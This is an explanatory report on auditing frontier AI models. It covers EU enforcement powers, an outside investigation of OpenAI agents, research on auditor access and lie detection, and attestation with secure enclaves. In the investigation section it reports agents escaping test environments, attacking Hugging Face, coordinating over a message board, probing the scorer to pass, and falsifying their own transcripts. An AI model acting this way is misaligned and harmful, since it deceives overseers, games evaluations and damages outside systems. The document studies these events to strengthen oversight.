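The Commission can appoint outside experts to conduct the evaluation. It can recruit them through an open call, hire them through public procurement or take them directly from the scientific panel, which has 60 independent members according to Verdict. It may also keep a standing list, which would save time in an urgent case.

When the European Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with a provider, including a competitor, during at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert but cannot choose a replacement. This removes the concern about repeat business that applies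 to auditors in the American states, although an expert could still hope for a job with the provider later.

The Commission also wants to depend less on the providers' computers. It is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise. A provider would find it much harder to interfere with a test on the Commission's machines. The evaluators would still have to establish that the copy they received was the model customers use.

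### Whether the rules leave room for attestation

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions attestation by chips, and neither requires a provider to supply it or the Commission to accept it.

The phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" seems broad enough to include hardware evidence, and the Commission specifies the means and conditions of access in each decision. It could, for example, ask a provider to run the model on chips that can attest to what they have loaded, so that evaluators could check whether they were testing the right weights. Another clause lets the Commission define how a provider shares information in real time, which might allow for signed reports from chips. A provider without suitable equipment could object that the demand was disproportionate, and no court has yet ruled on how broadly the wording applies.

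The regulation requires electronic signatures on documents that companies send to the Commission, but a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a document is accurate. An authorised manager could validly sign a spreadsheet that gives 31 days when the correct figure is 44.

Attestation would also come too late for the hypothetical training run. A chip can sign a record of its work only during the work or from measurements it stored at the time. The Commission could perhaps use attestation to check which model the company serves today, but not to recover a missing count of the operations performed last spring.

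### Corrective measures and fines

Suppose the Commission obtains the cloud company's records, and they show 44 days of training on the same 8,000 chips. The Commission could then require the provider to correct its documentation and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. If an evaluation raised serious concerns about the model, the Commission could also require safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

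If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. An understated compute figure alone would be unlikely to justify them, because the Commission would need some evidence that the model was dangerous.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file under confidentiality terms. They could use it to argue that the chips spent the extra 13 days on failed restarts or another model, so the Commission would need evidence of what the chips were computing as well as how long they ran.

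The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whether the provider breaches its duties, gives misleading answers or refuses access. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. A company may not keep its detailed training logs that long unless someone tells it to.

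### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler is probably better placed to know because he is a lawyer who represents providers. One set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

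The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about an AI system, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq adds that requests to model providers are binding and that ignoring one can lead to a fine. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, all the companies replied to the safety questions, and the Commission was still analysing the answers on 9 November.

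Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing. If so, even an honest report would be incomplete, and the threat of a fine for misleading answers would not help much.

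Whether the Act covers these incidents is also disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court agreed with the lawyers, companies might have grounds to refuse questions about escapes during testing, which are among the incidents a regulator would most want to examine.

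In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction. In November, Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to go on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

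## What an auditor needs to read

The European Commission sent OpenAI written questions about its escaped agents. Three outside researchers had already spent six days in OpenAI's offices, reading records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and were unusually open about what they could not see.

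### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined them under contract, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and started work that evening. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, for their analysis.

The attack grew out of a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out a task by issuing commands to a computer, and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and METR concluded that the agents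 were mainly looking for clues about the automatic scorer so that they could pass anyway. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but still took part. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
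2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last of these. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

The investigators read a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of records. They also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The other 5% or so of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which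 OpenAI offers to the public.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. According to METR, the report points out any other removal that was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but a company's own redacted report would offer them less assurance.

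*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the investigation as a sign that the question of auditors' authority is still unresolved. The paper mentions the three researchers, six days, seven questions, the lack of access to the main model, and OpenAI's right to redact. The investigators' own account confirms all five points and adds that OpenAI originally planned for two days, then invited the team back twice, and supplied a much larger set of transcripts for the last visit.

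None of this was compulsory. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger California's reporting law, SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. Unlike an air accident investigator, METR depends on companies to invite it in. It acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

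### Finding out how much was missing

On the first visit, the team began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. The first draft said the team could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them, which would all appear in a complete set of transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could identify which agent wrote the message for only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six, and estimated from a larger check of its own that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. The team had been studying a minority of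 the evidence, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion.

On 3 August, METR had proposed collecting a wider set of records, but OpenAI preferred to keep using the existing ones and state their limits clearly, because collecting more would take too long. After the test, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the investigators repeated the test on the combined set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and found a likely author for six more. They estimate that they ended up with records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

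The team could run this test of completeness only because it had two overlapping records of the same events. An auditor who received only the 285 or so early transcripts could have checked every line without learning that most of the activity was missing. The extra records also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

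### Why a system should not keep its own logs

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so some of them falsified their transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it cannot rule out that it missed subtler ones. In the reasoning that the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not a human investigator, but a falsified transcript would also mislead a human who relied on it.

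Agents could and often did edit the log files in their own workspaces. These edits did not affect the investigators' transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism, and the investigators found no case in which an agent had rewritten an earlier transcript entry. The transcripts still contained false entries because agents altered information before it reached the recorder. Keeping a log out of a system's reach can therefore prevent later editing, but it does not ensure that the entries are true.

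The message board was more exposed to tampering. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted it, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but it could not check because the transcripts from those days were outside its scope.

A developer could make such records harder to falsify. It could log each action from outside the agent's workspace and use separate network equipment to keep a second record of what the agent sent and received. It could also deposit a hash of each hour's logs with an outside party. The hash would expose later changes by the agents or the developer, but not entries that were already false when hashed. Exact times would also help auditors put events in order. OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the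 investigators had to estimate when each action happened.

Good logs are of limited use if nobody can read them. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the team gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they also made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

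GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them about the evidence, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model would have reduced this worry, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts.

### What the investigation could not answer

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. It also excluded the agents' use of similar message boards since May, any attacks on other targets for their own sake, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. A regulator deciding whether the company could safely resume would probably care more about these matters than about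 the order of events in July.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a fuller investigation should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's countermeasures would deal with the causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

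One OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another. More transcripts of the attack would not be enough to test that explanation. An investigator would need the training data, a record of the behaviour that training rewarded, and saved copies of the model from before and after the relevant stage. The investigator would also need to run those copies in controlled conditions, which nobody on the team could do even with the final model.

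### The argument over access

Auditors have black-box access if they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They have white-box access if they can also inspect its weights and internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues states its conclusion in its title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The intuition is that an auditor who can see how a model reached an answer can discover things that the answer doesn't reveal.

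An auditing game the following year gave this view some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams examine a model for an objective that the organisers had hidden in it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, and the team limited to an API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The game also involved too few teams to give a good estimate of how often either kind of access would succeed.

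Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what each kind of help is worth. They varied three resources. Access is how much the auditor sees for each query: the answer alone, then the model's numerical confidence in it, then the activations in its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. Data is the number of queries. Compute is the size of the auditor's own tool, a small neural network called a probe that learns to perform the audit. (They measure it in parameters, so it has nothing to do with the FLOP in a compute threshold.)

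A probe was trained at every combination of the three resources, and its performance was recorded. If two combinations give the same result, an auditor could accept more of one resource in exchange for less of another.

| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does a model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different query? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
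| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error in the estimated gap | AUROC | AUROC |

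AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Why access mattered for one audit and not another

If a model approves 60% of loan applicants in one group and 45% in another, the fairness gap is 0.15. In the experiment, a larger probe reduced the average error in estimates of such gaps by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, going from few queries to many reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing further into the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

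The gap in approval rates between two groups is a fact about the model's answers, so testing more applicants helps an auditor much more than knowing how the model handled the first few. An auditor who compares approval rates after testing two applicants from each group can only get a gap of 0, 0.5 or 1. With fifty from each group, the possible results are 0.02 apart.

Manipulation, by contrast, can produce a plausible answer. Suppose the auditor submits an applicant whom the model would reject, but the developer runs a similar applicant whom it would approve and reports that answer instead. The auditor has no reason to doubt "approved". In the experiment, probes that saw only the answers scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. The numerical confidence score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle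 layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the early layer still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. In the loan example, it might contain traces of the other applicant's income.

These gains bring the average score to only about 0.69. That average includes auditors limited to one query per model, who did badly at every level of access. Performance improved with more queries, up to about 100, but detection was not easy even with full access to the hidden layers.

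The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The simulated developer chose a substitute on which the model was about as confident as it was on the real query. When it instead chose the most similar input with the opposite answer, the confidence score alone allowed nearly perfect detection. A real developer could also fabricate the activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing an answer.

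An auditor with the weights could more simply run the query independently and compare the answers, though the experiment did not include this method. The comparison would settle the matter if the weights were the right ones.

Lie detection fell between the other two tasks. The hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each layer after that added 0.01 or less. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results also differed a good deal between models, so a rule about access that suited one model could be wrong for another. From the reply text alone, the score was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, and Mistral was the only model for which deeper layers kept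 helping.

An auditor could use such results when negotiating access with a developer. If the developer refuses to reveal hidden layers, thousands of extra queries would be a good substitute in a fairness audit and a tolerable one in this lie detection test, but useless for catching manipulated answers. In Illinois, where the auditor is entitled to whatever is reasonably necessary, such evidence could help decide what is necessary.

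### How far the experiments generalise

The exact figures probably don't carry over to frontier models. Each classifier in the first two tasks has five inputs and 865 parameters, and Goyal and colleagues trained it on invented data. They also trained their probes on more than a thousand similar models for which they knew the correct answers, whereas a real auditor usually has one model and doesn't know the answer. They present their method as a research tool for controlled conditions, which can show auditors and regulators general patterns. They also note that a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, so their scores are a minimum.

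The lie detection test used real language models, but its lies were artificial. In the training examples, the model had usually been told to deceive the user about simple facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on lies of the same type, but 0.67 on types absent from their training data, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. For one type, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing.

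More access and more data each sometimes made detection of new lies worse. The probes may have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to lie, which would not help with a model that lies for another reason. An auditor should therefore be very cautious about certifying a model as honest because a detector found no lies, even if the detector did well in earlier tests.

I think the broad explanation is sturdier than the numbers.

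A fairness gap will also be visible in a large model's outputs, and a substitute answer can still look plausible. It is not yet known how much access or data an auditor would need to reach a given level of confidence about a frontier model.

### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can publish the same conclusion after seeing very different amounts of evidence. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues are meant to make that difference visible to readers:

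- AAL-1, which the best audits reach today, mainly supports conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an examination of risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 would take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

They propose AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier developers in general and want the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They also want companies and auditors to start trials of the top two levels.

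The investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly on this scale. The team read raw reasoning and questioned staff, which is deep access by current standards. But it examined one incident and depended on OpenAI to find the records, so it would be hard to call the investigation a company-wide audit.

The incident does support the case for AAL-2's wider scope. The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit of its public products could have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues had argued six months earlier that audits should cover the systems a company uses internally as well as the ones it sells. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a chatbot might lapse when the company gives the chatbot a new tool.

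### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Someone who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, and training records may contain trade secrets or personal data. Black-box access has risks too. In research cited by Goyal and colleagues, outsiders used it to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data, copy its abilities into another model and get around its safeguards. A company that sells API access already accepts some of these risks from its customers. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire.

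One answer is staged access, in which the auditor starts with the least sensitive material that might settle the question and asks for more after showing why it is not enough. The investigation at OpenAI came to work this way without anyone planning it. The search for missing authors gave OpenAI a specific reason to release more transcripts, and OpenAI released them within days. But by then twelve days had passed since METR first proposed a wider set, and with a fixed deadline the thinner report would have been the final one. An audit contract could avoid this by stating in advance which findings entitle the auditor to more material and how quickly the company must provide it.

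The most sensitive material can stay in a secure review room on the company's premises, where the auditor would work on computers with no outside connection. The company would check the auditor's testing software for security before it was brought in, and check the results for secrets before they were taken out. The auditor could have access to the weights without taking a copy, by running tests on the company's machines and leaving with the scores. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and using AI-written summaries for material too sensitive even for that. The errors in the OpenAI investigation are a reason to use such summaries only as a last resort.

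A review room protects the company better than it protects the auditor. The company could watch which files the auditor opens and guess what the auditor suspects, although confidential testing in enclaves may eventually keep some of the auditor's questions private. The company could also use its check of what leaves the room to remove embarrassing findings along with the secrets. It would help to limit removals to specified kinds of technical detail, let the auditor say publicly whether a removal affected the conclusions, and give a regulator the full report.

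Another choice is how many people get deep access. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of evaluators embedded in companies with a larger body of outside auditors, who would see less but be more independent. The two groups could complement each other, with outsiders running the large tests that need only outputs and embedded evaluators examining weights and internal records when outputs are not enough.

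### Matching the material to the claim

An auditor's request for access is easier to justify when it is tied to a particular claim. Asking for "full access" is worse because it gives the company an easy reason to refuse and leaves the auditor without a clear place to look. The table covers eight claims a developer might make.

| Claim | Material the auditor needs | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
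| The model treats two groups alike | Outputs for a large, representative set of queries; deployment settings | How it treats people unlike those in the sample |
| The answers given to the auditor came from the model | Weights, so that the auditor can rerun the queries, or failing that, hidden-layer activations | Whether customers use the same model |
| The model has no hidden objective | Weights, training data, training code | Whether it has an objective that current methods cannot detect |
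| The company followed its safety policy before release | Dated test logs, approval records, staff interviews | Whether the policy was adequate |
| Customers use the model that the auditor tested | Hashes of both sets of weights; the code that serves the model; deployment settings, including filters, instructions and tools | Whether the company changes something afterward |
| No training run exceeded a compute limit | Compute records, job logs, training code, cloud invoices | Whether a run took place on undeclared chips |
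| An incident happened as the company described | Overlapping logs recorded outside the system's control, deployment settings, staff interviews | Why the system behaved as it did |
| The company has fixed the cause of an incident | Training data and code, saved copies of the model from before and after the fix, permission to run new tests | Whether the behaviour would return in conditions that nobody tested |

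## Attested tests that tie a result to a particular model

After an auditor tests a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether customers get the same one. A provider might switch to a smaller or more compressed model to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that use another model for a random share of requests, or that try to evade benchmarks, for example by sending only the test questions to the advertised model.

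Outsiders can look for signs that a service has substituted a different model by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy of the model it claims to run. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries a statistical test of this kind on 16 models from 10 families. The provider doesn't have to cooperate, but someone must already have a trustworthy copy, and the result is only a probability.

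If the provider cooperates, an auditor could get better evidence by running the safety test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. This is an isolated area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator. The chip can sign a record that ties the score to an exact set of weights, and the public service can later show that it has loaded the same weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system and a prototype built at the University of Cambridge.

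### How an attested test works

In the Cambridge design, the auditor never sees the weights and the provider never sees the test questions. The process has eight steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. (Location checks, the subject of the next section, start from the same identity.)
2. A server starts an enclave from published software, and the chip records a hash of that software, known as a measurement.
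3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs the public one together with the measurement, so the provider and the auditor can check that the key belongs to a genuine enclave with the right software.
4. The provider encrypts the model for that enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions. The enclave decrypts everything and hashes it.
5. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops the model or the test code from interfering with the rest of the system. It outputs a single overall score.
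6. The chip signs a record of the hashes and the score, which the enclave publishes in a log that anyone can read.
7. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes with approved ones, and checks that the record is recent enough.
8. Later, another enclave runs the public service. It downloads the test record and shuts down if the model it has loaded has a different hash. With each reply, the customer gets a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the test score.

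How recent a record must be depends on the claim. A record signed in March can be good evidence of a test in March, but it can't show which model is answering customers in June. To check the current service, a verifier sends the chip a new random number, and the chip includes it in the record it signs. An older record could not contain that number. Schnabl and colleagues leave this protection out of their published protocol, although they acknowledge a real system needs it.

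The protocol also has a small inconsistency. In the paper's text, the chip signs the score along with the hashes, but in the step-by-step listing it signs only the hashes, and the enclave publishes the score separately. In a system built from the listing, anyone who intercepted the score on its way to the log could change it from 60% to 90% without invalidating the signature. This would be easy to fix, but a regulator should check which fields the chip signs.

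*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to software that helps assess grant applications, and notes that the quality of the evidence depends on how current the verifier's list of approved hashes is. A failed check must also have consequences, such as a customer's app refusing to connect to the service. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a short guide from a standards body, warns that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody reads.

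### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which limited them to ordinary processors instead of the GPUs that normally run large models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, and compressed each weight to 4 bits to save memory. Inside the enclave, they ran the model on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (requests for summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave.

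| | Enclave | No enclave, same number of processor cores | No enclave, same hourly price | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
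| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about twice as much as running it on an ordinary processor and, according to the paper's table, about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper also gives an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for a processor outside the enclave.

The compressed model's MMLU score ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% over three runs. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this to randomness in how the model generates text, and a spread of that size is unsurprising with 500 questions. A provider could therefore repeat a test until it got a good score, and the signature on the best run would be genuine. The published log should help, because each enclave publishes a signed statement when it starts, and a regulator could ask about any start that has no result.

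The enclave can compress a model and sign the hashes of both versions, which shows that the small one came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could then test the compressed version and offer customers the full one, treating the test as an approximation. But in the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model, partly because of a difference in context length. A regulator would do better to require a test of the version that customers use.

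Much of the overhead should disappear on newer hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version running on GPUs with enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports a much lower overhead for Nvidia's GPU enclaves, under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests to fine-tuning, compression and chat sessions as well as tests, and that made common operations take less than 11% longer. The signature itself takes little time, about 1.2 seconds for a combined attestation by a processor and a GPU in *EnclaveX* (2026).

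Until recently, large models could not be tested this way because enclaves could not span several GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still lists this as the central limitation. By June, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, had run a 229-billion-parameter model in an enclave covering eight GPUs, with an overhead of about 3%. The overhead was 10% to 13% for training and 30% to 40% with bad configurations. These results suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an attested test. However, Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing vendor, and they did not measure traffic between machines, so the results don't show that an enclave could cover a large training run with similar overhead.

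### Changing the service after the test

A hypothetical company offers pharmacists a chatbot. Besides the model's weights, the chatbot has a system prompt and a filter. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, includes an instruction not to suggest doses for children. The filter scores each reply for danger and blocks any that score above 0.5, a limit stored in a settings file. After the chatbot passes an attested test, pharmacists complain that it refuses too often. The company could change the chatbot in several ways, and whether an attestation reveals the change depends on what the signed records cover.

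| Change after the test | Records cover only the weights | Records cover the weights, system prompt, filter and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the weights on pharmacists' questions | Revealed | Revealed |
| Compressing the weights to save money | Revealed | Revealed |
| Deleting the instruction about children | Missed | Revealed |
| Raising the filter's limit from 0.5 to 0.9 | Missed | Revealed |
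| Letting the model search the web | Missed | Missed, unless the records also cover tools |
| Sending some pharmacists to an untested model elsewhere | Missed, unless their software checks for a valid record | Missed, unless their software checks for a valid record |

The Cambridge design catches any change to the weights, since the service shuts down if the hashes differ. The system prompts in its tests are part of the audit material, so the model's hash doesn't cover them. If the pharmacy company added its own system prompt outside the enclave, it could delete the instruction about children and still show a matching model hash.

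A designer could fix this by measuring the prompt, but would have to remember everything else that affects the chatbot's behaviour. For example, recording a hash of the filter program would not reveal the change from 0.5 to 0.9, because only the settings file changes. An attacker who finds an unmeasured setting like this doesn't need to break any cryptography. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers such omissions perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. She points to a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, which found that incomplete measurement was a major source of weaknesses.

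An enclave usually measures its software at startup, so a fault in the operating system might let someone alter a file after the measurement. Designers can reduce this risk by leaving out software that the service doesn't need, especially anything that can install programs or change settings.

Complete measurement of a system is of little use if the auditor tested a different one. For ToxicChat, the prototype used a system prompt that only told the model to be a helpful assistant. A score from that test would be weak evidence about a pharmacy chatbot with its own instructions and filter, even if the service could prove it had loaded the same weights. The auditor should test the whole chatbot, including its instructions and filter.

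A hash also doesn't show whether a change was important or trivial. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the hash as completely as removing the safety instructions. A company that edits its prompt every week would therefore lose its audited status every week. It could rerun the test automatically after each edit, since the questions stay encrypted, but after seeing enough scores it might work out which edits raise the score. The auditor would need to replace some of the questions from time to time.

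The case in the last row of the table is harder to deal with. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second enclave on the same machine with a different model, and neither enclave would have access to information about the other. A regulator could open some ordinary customer accounts and check whether they receive valid records, but this check might well miss a provider that served only a few chosen customers from elsewhere.

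### What a valid signature supports

Suppose the log contains a valid record that a model gave toxic replies to 2.4% of 500 ToxicChat prompts. Attestation supports the conclusion that the test code ran on that model, but not that the code tests the right thing or that the model is safe.

There are good reasons to doubt that the code tests the right thing. In the prototype, a much smaller model judged whether each reply was toxic, and it may have made mistakes. Only 1.78% of the prompts, about nine in 500, were jailbreak attempts, which are messages designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model that returned a blank reply to every prompt would presumably score 0% for toxicity, and the chip would sign that result.

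The people who approve the test have to judge its quality. In the Cambridge design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the code and questions in advance, and the hash lets them confirm that the enclave used that version. Someone also has to read the rest of the software before its hash means much. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to one company's enclaves, that a measurement "is identity, not behavior". A program with a hidden backdoor still has a valid hash.

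Even a well-designed test cannot prove that a model is safe, because users will send requests that the test didn't cover, and the model might recognise the test and behave differently. But an attested record shows which model took the test and what it scored, which outsiders would otherwise have to take on the developer's word. Attested records can also expose a bad test, because a customer who receives a dangerous reply can give its signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced it.

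### Whom the verifier has to trust

An attestation replaces trust in the model provider with trust in a smaller group. For the prototype, that group is mainly Amazon, which supplies the secure hardware and runs the cloud that hosts it.

The manufacturer comes first because everyone else relies on its design. Users of AMD's enclaves take several things about the company and its chips on trust, and outsiders can check little of this. Asad and colleagues list these assumptions, which include that the chips have no deliberate backdoors, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, and that the firmware, the chip's built-in software, has no exploitable flaws.

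A false record signed with a stolen chip key would pass every check in step 7 above. Someone able to certify new keys could produce such a record without a chip. This is probably a modest risk for an ordinary commercial audit, since a chipmaker has little to gain from helping one customer cheat and a lot to lose. The risk is greater if a government can pressure the chipmaker, or if the chipmaker and the AI developer are the same company.

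According to Asad and colleagues, researchers exploited firmware flaws to extract a root secret from the first AMD chips with this type of enclave, which let them forge attestation reports. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws, so a verifier should check the firmware version in each report and reject versions with known flaws.
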